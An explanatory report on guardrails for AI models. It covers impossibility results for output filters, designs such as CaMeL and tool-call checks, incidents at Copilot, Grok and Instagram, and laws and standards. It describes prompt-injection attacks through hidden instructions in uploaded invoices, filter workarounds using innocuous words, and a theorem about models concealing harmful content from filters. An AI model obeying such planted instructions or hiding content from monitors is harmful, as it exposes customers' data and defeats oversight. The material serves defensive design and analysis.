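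Their theorem about output filters is stronger. A model can hide harmful content in the wording of its replies so that no efficient filter can detect it, even one that runs for longer than the model. The theorem allows the true measure of harm to take far longer to compute than any filter can run.

Ball and colleagues prove that no efficient external filter works for every possible model, which leaves open whether one works well enough for a particular model. They admit that the model they construct "may exhibit contrived behavior", but reply that weaknesses that once looked artificial have led to real attacks, such as the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. That is a good reason to take the construction seriously, but it doesn't support their conclusion that filters outside the model cannot achieve safety.

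The conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), repeats the qualification that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. A promise has to be readable to mislead a customer, so the insurer has little reason to worry about a message that only a long computation could reveal. The theorem is more relevant to a case the paper mentions, a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients.

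### The argument from Gödel's theorem

NIST has announced a broader result, that "we can never render AI completely unassailable using conventional security models". One of its scientists, Vassilev (2025), proves this in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*. The proof uses statements of the form "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n". For a large enough n, some of these statements are true, but no checker can verify any of them. If a checker could, a program shorter than n could search for a verified statement and print its prompt, which would make the statement false.

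Vassilev's proof doesn't establish its conclusion that some harmful prompts will evade any policy. The unverifiable statement is about how far a prompt can be compressed, and a filter can recognise a forbidden prompt without knowing that. For example, a filter can exactly enforce a ban on a fixed list of phrases, which contradicts the conclusion. Amer and colleagues' condition is more useful because it separates the policies a filter can enforce exactly from those it can't. Vassilev's practical advice to keep searching for new attacks and updating the rules is sensible even without the proof.

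### Error rates in ordinary use

A filter can make infinitely many errors and still err rarely in practice. Amer and colleagues show that, for any policy and any pattern of use, there is a filter that never misses and wrongly blocks as small a share of traffic as the operator likes. Suppose that 10,000 different replies make up 99% of the assistant's traffic. A filter that passes only the permitted ones among them, and blocks everything else, never misses and raises false alarms on less than 1% of traffic. Someone would still have to judge the 10,000 replies correctly, and free-form chat is too varied for such a short list to cover most of it. But the example shows that the theorem sets no minimum on the average error.

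A low average error doesn't protect against attackers, who choose the cases where the filter fails. If a share α of uses comes from attackers, they succeed with probability σ, and each success costs at least λ, then

expected loss per use ≥ α × σ × λ

If one use in 1,000 comes from an attacker, 5% of attacks succeed, and each successful attack causes a loss of £10,000, the expected loss is at least £0.50 per use, or £500,000 over a million uses. This holds however well the filter handles ordinary traffic, and even if the policy is decidable.

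### Harm from blocking too much

When a filter can't be exact, blocking anything doubtful reduces the risk of releasing dangerous text but causes false alarms. Amer and colleagues object that accepting those false alarms for the sake of safety assumes that withholding text is harmless. A filter may suppress a warning, a remedy or a criticism that would have exposed a fault in the filtering policy. Users can't easily notice this, because they don't know what they would have read.

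The theorem doesn't show that the blocked texts matter, since infinitely many of them could be worthless. A stronger argument assumes that a safety guarantee requires the filter to pass every permitted text whose absence could do harm. If every permitted text could be one of these, the filter would have to pass them all while still blocking every forbidden text, which is impossible when the policy is undecidable. A weaker guarantee may still be possible, because several texts can often serve the same need.

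The writer Mike Loukides describes a false alarm set off by instructions that Claude had written. The instructions described the site Hacker News with the phrase "vulnerabilities, exploits, threat reporting", which triggered the guardrails of Anthropic's Sonnet model. Loukides reworded the description, but the original session kept repeating the error message whatever the prompt. This false alarm only wasted time, but similar ones could hinder people who defend computer systems, because they need to read about vulnerabilities.

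In the insurer's case, a customer with a burst pipe might need to read "Turn off the water at the mains and call a plumber. Your contract covers emergency call-outs." A cautious filter could mistake the second sentence for a promise and block the whole reply, including the urgent advice. In the earlier cost example, a false alarm cost £10. If one false alarm in 100 led to £1,000 of extra damage, the average cost would be about £20, and the best threshold would rise from 0.02 to about 0.04.

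Amer and colleagues advise against rules of the form "the system must never output X" when X depends on meaning or effect. The policy should state which errors are tolerated, at what rate, under what use and against which attackers, and who reviews the mistakes. The insurer might accept a filter that misses at most 5% of promises in ordinary traffic and blocks at most one permitted reply in 1,000. It might also set a separate limit for a test with hired attackers and give the claims department the authority to suspend the rule. Statistical guarantees can support the figures for ordinary traffic, but not the limit for attackers.

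## Is it better to build safeguards in or to add them afterwards?

The insurer could try to keep within such limits in three ways. It could launch the assistant with no check on its replies and have staff review the logs. It could add a filter to the finished assistant. Or it could build safeguards into the system, so that the search returns only the logged-in customer's documents, ordinary code checks every tool call, and a filter checks every reply before release.

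### How the three designs differ

| | Log review | Added filter | Built-in design |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can prevent | The same error happening again | The release of a bad reply | The release, and any retrieval or payment before it |
| Information it can use | Whole conversations, complaints and many customers at once | The reply, and often the question | The customer's identity, the source of each document and the action about to run |
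| Main cost | Staff time | Computation on every reply, and false alarms | Engineering before launch |
| Changing a rule | New instructions for reviewers | A new policy, pattern or threshold | Possibly changes to the search, the tools or the stored data |

After a log review, the insurer can withdraw a mistaken promise, perhaps before the customer orders the floor, but it can't undo revealing who reported the leak. A filter on replies can prevent both errors, but it can't prevent a payment that the assistant has already made.

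A filter added afterwards often lacks information it needs. *AgentTrust* gives the example of a command that deletes every file on a computer. A text classifier classifies the command by the words around it, not by whether the deletion can be reversed. Likewise, the insurer's filter can't tell whether a name in a reply is the customer's own unless the insurer also sends it the customer's name. Sending the name means changing the surrounding system, which is a step towards a built-in design.

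The insurer is answerable to its customers under all three designs, whoever supplied the parts. In a 2024 case, Air Canada had to pay a customer whom its chatbot had misled. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) cites the case as a risk for companies that use agents. The designs differ more in whether the insurer can trace an error to someone who can fix it. If a rented model writes a promise and another company's filter passes it, each supplier can blame the other. In a built-in design, the insurer can name one person responsible for the search, another for the payment check and another for the filter.

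### A day with 200 leaks

Suppose that, with no safeguards, the assistant would reveal another customer's data in 200 replies a day. Reviewers who find 90% of these leaks would identify 180, but only after the replies had been sent. A filter that catches 90% before they are sent would let 20 through. In the built-in design, the insurer first removes 95% of the sensitive data before it reaches the model. If this prevents 95% of the leaks, 10 remain, and the same filter catches nine of them, so one leak a day still reaches a customer.

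The last figure assumes that the filter is as good at catching the remaining 10 leaks as it was at catching the original 200. In general,

leaks released = 200 × m₁ × m₂

where m₁ is the share of leaks that survive the removal of data, and m₂ is the share of those survivors that the filter misses. If both steps use the same name detector, and that detector overlooks "novak" in lower case, the leaks that survive are the ones the filter is also likely to miss.

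| How the errors are related | m₂ | Leaks released per day |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 1 |
| Some shared blind spots | 30% | 3 |
| A correlation of 0.4 | 62% | 6 |
| The filter misses everything that the first step misses | 100% | 10 |

Kohli found a correlation of about 0.4 between the errors of different language models acting as judges. The insurer can aim for less overlap in errors by using different information at each step. For example, it can restrict the search to the customer's own number and have the filter look for names from other people's claims.

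Even in the worst case, the two steps together let through half as many leaks as the filter alone, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the built-in design has two safeguards and the added filter is only one. If the insurer added a second filter that missed 5% of leaks, independently of the first, it would also end up with one leak a day. The arithmetic therefore supports using more than one safeguard, but the case for building them in has to rest on information an added filter doesn't have access to or problems it can't stop.

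### Agents with and without checks on their tools

Hong and colleagues measured the effect of having code check an agent's tool calls. They gave agents the full policy in the system prompt and ran them on three sets of tasks. In one condition the agent had to follow the policy by itself, and in the other, code also rejected any call that broke a rule the code could test. For example, before the agent could cancel a ticket, the code confirmed that the ticket belonged to the person asking.

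| Tasks | Model | Runs that broke a testable rule, without checks | Success without checks | Success with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 airline bookings | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| 50 airline bookings | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| 100 requests to an in-car assistant | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| 300 tasks with medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the checks on, no run broke a testable rule, but that is true by construction. More surprisingly, the agents completed at least as many tasks as they did without the checks. The gains are small enough to be chance on airline bookings, but not on the other two sets. After reading the records of the runs, Hong and colleagues suggest that this is because a rejected call returns an error message naming the broken rule. The agent then tries something permitted, whereas without the check it would have finished with the wrong result.

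GPT-4o and GPT-5 are now old models, and the drop from 52% to 20% suggests that newer ones would break fewer rules. Attackers would raise the rate of rule-breaking again. When simulated users tried to manipulate the medical agent, it broke a testable rule in 62% of runs.

Code could enforce 93 of the 126 rules that Hong and colleagues examined, and all but five of the 93 needed only simple means, such as comparing two numbers or asking the user to confirm. The other 33 concerned matters such as tone, invented facts, or whether a customer had "explicitly" asked for compensation. The insurer's rule about promises is like these 33, but the insurer can still enforce part of it by having code write any message about a decided claim from a fixed template.

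Hong and colleagues wrapped these checks around existing tools, although the checks look like built-in safeguards. In the airline test, 6 of the 16 tools needed an extra field, such as the customer's number, so that the code had enough information to apply the rule. This suggests that a safeguard's position and the information it receives matter more than when it was added. Building it in early is mainly a way to make sure that the right position and information are available.

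### CaMeL, a design that doesn't need to detect attacks

Suppose a customer uploads a plumber's invoice and asks the assistant to add it to the claim and state the total. Someone has hidden an instruction in the invoice to email the whole claims file to an outside address. An ordinary agent reads the invoice before deciding what to do next, so the hidden instruction can influence its decision. A filter might not recognise the instruction as an attack.

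Language models receive instructions and data as one stream of text, so attackers can disguise one as the other. Computers once had the same weakness, because they keep programs and data in the same memory. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes the remedy, which is to mark each area of memory as either data that the computer may change or code that it may run. Language models have no equivalent. The paper concludes that teaching a model to tell instructions from data does not create a firm boundary, and that software outside the model has to label untrusted data and check what the agent does with it.

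CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, applies this idea to agents. It uses two language models. As *SPA* (2026) explains, a privileged model makes the plan without ever reading untrusted content, and a quarantined model reads the untrusted content. For the invoice, the privileged model would use only the customer's request to write a short program:

1. Open the uploaded file.
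2. Ask the quarantined model for the total, as a number.
3. Attach the file to this customer's claim.
4. Tell the customer the total.

Ordinary software then runs the program. The hidden line reaches the quarantined model in step 2, but that model has no tools, and the program has no step that sends an email. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) states the general principle that untrusted content stays inside the program's variables, so it can't change the order of the steps or add new ones.

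A fixed plan can still include a dangerous step. If the customer asks the assistant to email the claim summary to the address on the invoice, whoever wrote the invoice chooses where the summary goes. CaMeL therefore also checks permissions before each tool call. It could refuse to send claims data to an address from an untrusted file, or ask the customer first.

None of this requires the software to recognise an attack, so rewording the hidden line does not help an attacker. But the attacker can still corrupt a value. If the quarantined model reads "total: £9,000" in white text on a white background, the customer may get the wrong total. CaMeL also does nothing about a promise that the model writes without any attack, because its guarantee, like that of the monitors in the previous section, is about actions.

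### What a fixed plan can't do

The main difficulty is that a plan made before the agent reads anything can't take account of what it then reads. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* says that developers have applied CaMeL and similar designs only where the agent has a small set of well-defined actions with known effects. Websites don't offer such a set. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) make the same point about repairing software, where an agent has to run the program, read the error and revise its plan. They write that existing designs of this kind often lose much of their usefulness and need a lot of engineering for each task. They are arguing for their own design, but *Kaer* (2026) also notes that a plan fixed in advance has to cover everything that might happen.

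The insurer's customers would run into this limit quickly. No one can plan the steps for "Read the plumber's report and do whatever it recommends" before reading the report. "What is the status of my claim?" works well because it needs the same two steps every time.

Later designs return a little information to the planner. In *Kaer*, other agents can report a problem only by choosing from a fixed list, so an upload tool might return "file too large" or "wrong format" but not free text. A malicious agent can still send a false report, but only one from the list. The system accepts a repaired plan only if the plan satisfies the written policies or the user has explicitly authorised it.

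Hu and colleagues use two nearly identical agents. One reads everything but can't act, and the other acts but reads only short hints from the first. They limit the length of the hints because, in their experience, only a long text can persuade the strongest models to abandon their instructions. In their tests, this prevented prompt injection and kept task success high. But this protection depends on an observation about current models, whereas CaMeL's depends on the structure of the program. As a further precaution, Hu and colleagues run an off-the-shelf prompt-injection detector on each hint, so their design combines a built-in safeguard with an added filter.

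In the earlier defences that *Trident* (2026) compares, no planner that was kept from seeing raw untrusted text could decide on an important new action based on that text without asking the user. This trade-off may be hard to avoid, but an insurer could reasonably settle for asking the user, since few customers would mind confirming an unusual step.

### The case for added filters

Many companies cannot change how their assistant works internally, because they rent the model and buy the chat software. They find out what goes wrong in the first week of use, and they can install a filter themselves to address it.

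*Guardrailing large language models with TrustyAI Guardrails Orchestrator* (Misiura, Xu and Dahlem, 2025) describes a service that keeps safeguards separate from the model. The orchestrator, which Red Hat's engineers developed with IBM Research, stands between the user and the model and calls separate detector programs. Each request lists the detectors to use on the input and on the output. The detectors can be classifiers or patterns, and when one flags a text, the orchestrator sends the user a warning instead of passing the text on.

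A configuration file holds the network addresses of the model and each detector, along with each detector's threshold. An insurer can therefore change its model provider and keep its detectors, or make a filter stricter by changing one number, without retraining the model. The orchestrator can also run the detectors without calling a model, so the insurer could use the same software on last month's logs. The article gives no error rates, which would depend on the detectors. The request in its example contains the conversation and the names of the model and detectors but no information about the logged-in user, so this set-up would not solve the problem of the neighbour's name.

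Added filters can also check actions. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a guard model to judge each tool call before it runs. The training examples come in pairs that share a history but differ in the action at the risky step, so the guard has to learn from the action itself. On two sets of agent tasks, the guard cut the average rate of successful attacks by 77.3%, while the agents' usefulness fell by 2.8 points. That is a large benefit from a component that leaves the agent unchanged, although about 23% of the attacks that used to succeed still did.

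More basically, designers can't foresee every failure. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) describes a system in which separate components plan an action, check it against the policy, run it and audit it. Each approval covers only the exact action that was checked and works only once. The system cut the share of successful attacks from 98.3% to 7.7%. Yet even in this carefully planned system, testing revealed four software faults that the design review had missed. Much of the protection came from a standard operating-system sandbox, which limits what any program can reach. That layer alone cut the success rate from 30.8% to 7.7%. The system also refused 11.1% of legitimate actions, so building safeguards in does not avoid false alarms.

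The Zheng and Jing studies used different attacks, agents and tasks, so comparing Zheng's 77.3% with Jing's fall of about 92% can't show that the built-in design is better. Hong and colleagues compared their checks with instructions in a prompt, not with a guard model. Nobody appears to have compared log review, an added filter and a built-in design on the same assistant, with the same traffic and budget. Such a study would need to count the leaks released, the legitimate replies blocked and the engineering hours. It would also need to change a rule halfway through and time how long each design takes to adapt, because an added filter ought to do best on that measure.

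### The case for reviewing logs

Reviewers prevented none of the 200 leaks, but they can find out why the leaks happened. Suppose 150 of the 180 they found came from the search system confusing neighbours with similar addresses. If an engineer then fixed the search, the assistant would produce about 50 leaks a day, and the filter would let through five instead of 20. No filter would have identified the cause, because a filter checks each reply separately.

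Finding leaks doesn't require anyone to read every reply. If the assistant writes 20,000 replies a day and 200 of them contain leaks, the leak rate is 1%. A random sample of 500 replies would contain five leaks on average, and the chance of finding none is under 1%. At three minutes a reply, discovering a fault that affects 200 people a day would take 25 hours of work. Random sampling is of little use for finding rare errors, just as it is for finding a filter's misses.

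Some problems are visible only across many replies. If a customer extracts the neighbour's surname with twenty yes-or-no questions, each answer looks harmless on its own, but the full log looks odd. A filter may block customers who write in Polish three times as often as those who write in English, and the blocked customers would have no way to know. Reviewers can also check what happened after the replies, for instance by comparing complaints about unpaid claims with what the assistant told those customers. This may reveal a misleading phrase that nobody had thought to forbid.

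Log review finds errors only after they have affected someone. That may be acceptable for an awkward phrase, but hardly for a medical detail or a payment to a thief. Log review also requires the insurer to keep conversations it might prefer to delete.

### Confidential emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Incidents from 2026 show how each kind of safeguard can fail, though not how often, since nobody reports the leaks that a safeguard prevented.

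Microsoft lets an organisation exclude emails and files labelled "confidential" from its Copilot assistant. This limits the data that the model receives, as in the insurer's built-in design. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test in which the rule worked on a labelled email about an invented project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content.

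On 21 January 2026, customers reported that Copilot was using labelled emails anyway. In an advisory on 3 February, Microsoft blamed a code fault that let Copilot pick up items in Sent Items and Drafts despite their labels. A week later, Microsoft was still rolling out the fix. Office365ITPros remarks that checking Sent Items seems an easy test to run before release, because confidential messages end up there.

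The harm was probably limited. Microsoft told ITPro that the affected emails were ones the user had written, and that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. If so, one built-in safeguard failed while another, the ordinary access control on mailboxes, worked. An added filter on the replies could have helped only if it checked the labels with different code. Searching for confidential-sounding text instead would have been guesswork. People found the fault by noticing wrong outputs, which is an informal kind of log review.

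### Sexualised images from Grok

Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI and also answers users publicly on the social network X. In late December 2025, X added a button for editing images with Grok, including pictures of other people. Within days, users were producing sexualised images of real women and children. Estimates of the number of images run into the millions. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated about 3 million between 29 December and 8 January.

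The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) lists filters that the companies say Grok already had on inputs and outputs, including classifiers that looked for words such as "child". Users got round them with innocent words such as "paint" and "floss". The companies began to investigate on 28 December, blocked such requests to the public Grok account on 8 January and extended the block to the other versions on 14 January. In a statement quoted by DW, X said that the Grok account could no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis.

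The commissioner found that robust safeguards at the outset could likely have prevented the harm while still leaving users with an image editor. This judgement is untested, but the dates support it. The companies introduced the block in under two weeks during a crisis, so they could presumably have done so before launch. They had also assessed the risks poorly. xAI rated the occasional generation of such images as a "low" risk and made no separate assessment of the public account, reasoning that it processed no new kinds of data. The commissioner objected that this account posts its images where everyone in the thread can see them.

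The later measures did have an effect. AI Forensics, another nonprofit, found people in minimal clothing in over half of the images it sampled around the end of December, and in close to 10% by the middle of January. X reported only that violations had fallen by about half, and the commissioner complained that the starting figure was unknown. The AI Forensics samples also show why review after release is useful, since no check on a single image could have shown that half the output contained people in minimal clothing. Complaints alone revealed much less of the problem. By 6 March, X had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada.

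The companies argued that users are primarily responsible for what they generate. The commissioner disagreed, because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it to the public. By June 2026 the companies had added further safeguards, but the commissioner still considered the matter unresolved because they had not shown that the safeguards worked.

### Password resets at Instagram

Meta used an AI-assisted support tool to help people regain access to their Instagram accounts. Between 17 April and 31 May 2026, attackers may have been able to use it to reset other people's passwords, according to Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026). They could then have read private messages, among other things. Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta’s AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* puts the number of accounts at 20,225. Meta said that the tool had worked as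 intended, but that a bug in a separate part of the code had stopped the system from properly verifying an email address.

A working check that the email address matched the account, made before the system sent the link, could have stopped the attackers. A better model would not have helped, nor would a filter on the tool's replies, because "I have sent you a link to reset your password" contains nothing to block. Afterwards, Meta turned the tool off, cancelled unused links and made the affected users reset their passwords, but it couldn't undo any access the attackers had already had to people's messages.

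The insurer faces the same risk if its assistant can change the bank account where a customer's claims are paid. Code should check who is asking before the change takes effect, and a tester should then log in as one customer and try to change another's bank details.

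## Do law and security standards require built-in safeguards?

European law requires the insurer to design data protection into its assistant but lets it choose how. No EU rule for an ordinary customer chatbot specifically requires an output filter, a redactor or a confidence score. Security standards give more specific advice, but the insurer may ignore it unless a law or contract refers to it. China's rules are the most specific about what a filter must stop.

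### Article 25 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law, and Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU. The GDPR's *Article 25 Data protection by design and by default* (2016) binds the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Here the controller is the insurer, even if it rents the model and buys the filter. The duty begins when the insurer chooses its means of processing and lasts as long as the processing does, so the insurer has to consider details like the neighbour's name before any customer uses the system, rather than wait for a complaint.

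The controller must take "appropriate" measures, given the state of the art, the cost, the nature and purpose of the processing, and the likelihood and severity of the risks to people. An assistant that reads medical reports therefore needs stronger protection than one that gives out opening hours. A detector that was adequate at launch may become inadequate as the state of the art advances.

Under Article 25, the system should also, by default, use only the personal data that each purpose needs. This limit applies to how much data it collects, what it does with the data, how long it stores them and who can see them. For example, the assistant doesn't need a note about the neighbour to explain whether a contract covers water damage.

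The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, says in *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* that the duty also covers systems already in use. The insurer therefore can't use its assistant's age as a defense.

The board's clearest statement on how Article 25 applies to language models came in 2024, when its ChatGPT taskforce wrote that a company can't excuse a breach by claiming that compliance was technically impossible, since the duty already applied when the company chose how to process personal data. According to Mondaq's *AI ChatGPT and the EDPB regulatory insights from taskforce report*, the company must also prove that its measures work. The insurer therefore couldn't answer a complaint by citing the theorem that some policies have no exact filter, but it wouldn't need to, because the law requires only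 appropriate measures.

The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, on AI models, lists output filters among the measures that can keep a model from generating personal data, but it doesn't analyze Article 25 in detail. *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (Barberá, 2025) gives practical advice, and its first worked case is a chatbot for customer queries. The EDPB commissioned that work but warns that it doesn't necessarily reflect the board's official position.

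### Whether a filter or a redactor is enough

Redaction and output filtering can both count towards the duty in Article 25 of the GDPR. The article gives pseudonymisation as an example of a suitable measure, and a redactor pseudonymises data when it swaps names for numbered placeholders and keeps the list of matches separately. An output filter helps to stop one customer's data from reaching another.

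Neither is likely to be enough alone. If the search fetches the handler's note and a filter then removes the neighbour's name from the reply, the insurer has still passed the neighbour's data to a model unnecessarily. Checking the reply also cannot enforce other GDPR principles, such as the limit on how long a company may store data.

The burden of proof also makes testing important, so the insurer would want a count of leaks in its own correspondence as well as a vendor's benchmark score.

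Before Article 25 took effect, Bygrave (2017) argued in *Data Protection by Design and by Default* that it lacked the incentives needed to get privacy "hardwired" into systems, and that its flaws would probably limit its influence on development. The wording supports some of that pessimism, since it lists factors for engineers to weigh but doesn't specify an acceptable miss rate.

### High-risk systems under the AI Act

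The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, including some used in hiring, education and credit assessment. In insurance, the high-risk class covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. The insurer's assistant, which answers questions about damaged floors, probably falls outside it. If the company offers the assistant in the EU, it has the much lighter duty of making sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system.

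For a high-risk system, Article 9 requires risk management over the system's whole life. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must identify foreseeable risks and deal with them in a set order. It should first remove or reduce each risk through design, as far as technically feasible, and then add controls where appropriate for risks it can't eliminate. It must also give users the information they need. The provider has to test the system before release against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it defined beforehand, and later take monitoring results into account.

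This is the closest any of these texts comes to ranking built-in safeguards above added ones. A provider that could restrict a search, but instead let it fetch everything and filtered the replies, would need to explain why. An output filter can still be one of the controls for the remaining risk.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The system must also withstand errors and faults as far as possible, perhaps with a backup or a fail-safe plan, and resist outsiders who try to alter its outputs. These requirements don't include a confidence score on each answer, so a provider could declare that its system is right 94% of the time without indicating which answers are likely to be wrong.

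These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the duties would have started.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| New bans on certain sexual images and child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
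| High-risk systems covered by the product laws in Annex I, such as those for medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The amended law also exempts many older systems. A high-risk system already on the market by its compliance date has to meet the high-risk duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030. A private company could therefore launch a system in 2027 and avoid the duties for years as long as it didn't change the design significantly. This gives companies a reason to avoid major design changes, even though safeguards need regular revision.

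### A ban that depends on missing safeguards

The new bans, which began to apply three days ago, make legality depend on safeguards more directly than the high-risk duties do. They cover AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider may not market a system made for that purpose, or a general image tool that lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards if such output is foreseeable and reproducible.

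Those safeguards must reliably prevent the output and correct misuse that people observe or report. A filter would not be enough if nobody read complaints, and handling complaints without a filter would probably not be enough either. A recital, which explains the law but imposes no duty of its own, lists examples including data cleaning, refusal training, output controls, content filtering and abuse detection. The European Union thus leaves open the choice between built-in and added safeguards and judges them by their results. According to the recital, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely.

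Grok's early filters would probably have failed this test. Under the recital, providers should account for foreseeable workarounds, and users got past the filters by changing a few words. But the ban doesn't cover partly nude pictures that show no intimate parts, so many of the bikini images in the scandal would have fallen outside it.

The Canadian privacy commissioner's 2026 finding on Grok is the closest thing to a decision on missing safeguards, but under the Canadian law that applied, the commissioner can only recommend changes and has to go to court to enforce them. Italy's data protection authority can impose fines, and in 2025 it fined Luka, which makes the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million, partly because Luka had no working check on users' ages. That decision gives little guidance on output filters, because an age check controls who can use the chatbot.

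### Advice from NIST and OWASP

NIST's generative AI profile, *AI 600-1* (2024), is voluntary. It lists twelve risks, including leaks of personal data and "confabulation", NIST's term for false content that a model states confidently. It suggests some 200 actions, including installing content filters, using anonymisation or similar privacy techniques, and checking the sources an answer cites. The filters may follow fixed rules or use additional machine-learning models to flag inputs and outputs. The profile sets no error rate or confidence threshold.

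Voluntary guidance can affect a company's legal liability. Under the Texas AI law that took effect in January 2026, a company that discovers its own violation through internal review may have a defence if it substantially follows this profile or another recognised framework.

OWASP, a nonprofit community that publishes security guidance, keeps a Top 10 of risks for applications built on language models. The latest edition is dated 3 August 2026 (OWASP, 2026) and is the first to base its ranking on recorded incidents as well as a vote. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security vendor Invicti, reports 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The vote counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter.

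Sensitive information disclosure remains second on the OWASP list, and it is the only entry on which the vote and the incident data fully matched. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* notes that the entry covers leaks through tool calls, logs and written reasoning as well as through the answer. A redactor applied only to the answer would miss leaks through the other three. Superblocks' *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* lists output filtering and data minimisation among the remedies.

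Improper output handling, which fell from fifth place to tenth, concerns output that another program accepts without checking. It has little to do with whether a reply breaks an organisation's policy. Suppose a plumber's invoice contains a hidden instruction for the insurer's assistant to include a picture in its reply, and the picture's web address contains the customer's claim number. The chat window loads the picture automatically, which sends the number to the attacker's server. A filter that looks for promises would not catch this. The insurer could prevent it by having the window load pictures only from approved addresses. Invicti reports that the new edition covers this route explicitly, so the lower rank doesn't mean the risk is narrower.

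Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record, and it finished seventh. Prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone, but the vote kept it in first place. OWASP attributes its low incident count to good defences. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attacks succeeded and nobody noticed or reported them.

The new edition advises building the surrounding system so that a fooled model breaks nothing important, rather than trying "to build a model that cannot be fooled". SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports the advice that hidden instructions should never be the only means of enforcing a policy. The insurer's line "never promise payment" in the system prompt is one such instruction. OWASP has also taken over an Agent Control Standard, meant to help companies enforce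 limits on running agents.

### China's prescribed content controls

The European texts mostly leave companies to write their own policies, while China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, set much of the policy for them. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and may not generate content that, for example, incites people to overthrow the socialist system. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must also carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms.

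TC260-003 (2024), a technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, sets numerical thresholds for safeguards. It calls for a list of at least 10,000 keywords and two banks of test questions, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. The model should refuse at least 95% of a sample from the first bank and at most 5% of a sample from the second. With 300 questions in each sample, it may wrongly answer up to 15 and wrongly refuse up to 15. A national standard on the same subject followed in 2025.

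Unlike the other texts here, the Chinese document sets limits on both misses and false alarms. But the government defines what counts as an error. A model that refuses to discuss a banned political topic passes the test, even if its answer would have been true or useful.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The insurer's rule about promises is not in any statute, but a court or tribunal may hold the company to what its chatbot writes. The best-known example is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that someone who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It linked to a page with the correct rule, which did not allow such requests after travel. Moffatt bought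 two flights and applied within the 90 days, but got no refund.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told Moffatt. The British Columbia tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the company was responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or in a chatbot's reply. It found negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The link to the right page did not excuse the airline, since customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another. Moffatt won $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

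The ruling doesn't establish that a company must install guardrails. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the kind of chatbot it used, so the decision doesn't show whether a language model was involved. The conversation took place weeks before ChatGPT's release. The tribunal never discussed filters or what reasonable care would have required, and its small-claims decisions do not bind other courts. It also rejected the airline's contractual defence because Air Canada had not produced the contract, so another company with clear written terms might have a stronger defence.

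A groundedness check against the bereavement page could have caught the error. The tribunal did not have to decide whether having such a check would count as reasonable care if the check failed.

### Which components each text requires

| Text | Legal force | Output filter | Redaction | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 25 | Binding | Left open | Left open, but pseudonymisation is a named example | Left open |
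| AI Act, high-risk duties | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Left open | Left open | Left open, but the provider must declare overall accuracy |
| AI Act, new image bans | Binding since 2 December 2026 | Left open, but filtering is a named example | Left open | Left open |
| NIST AI 600-1 | Voluntary | Recommended | Anonymisation recommended | Left open |
| OWASP Top 10 | Voluntary | Recommended | Data minimisation recommended | Left open |
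| China's measures and 2024 technical document | Measures binding, document advisory | Stopping illegal content required, keyword lists recommended | Left open | Left open |
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Binds only the parties | Not discussed | Not discussed | Not discussed |
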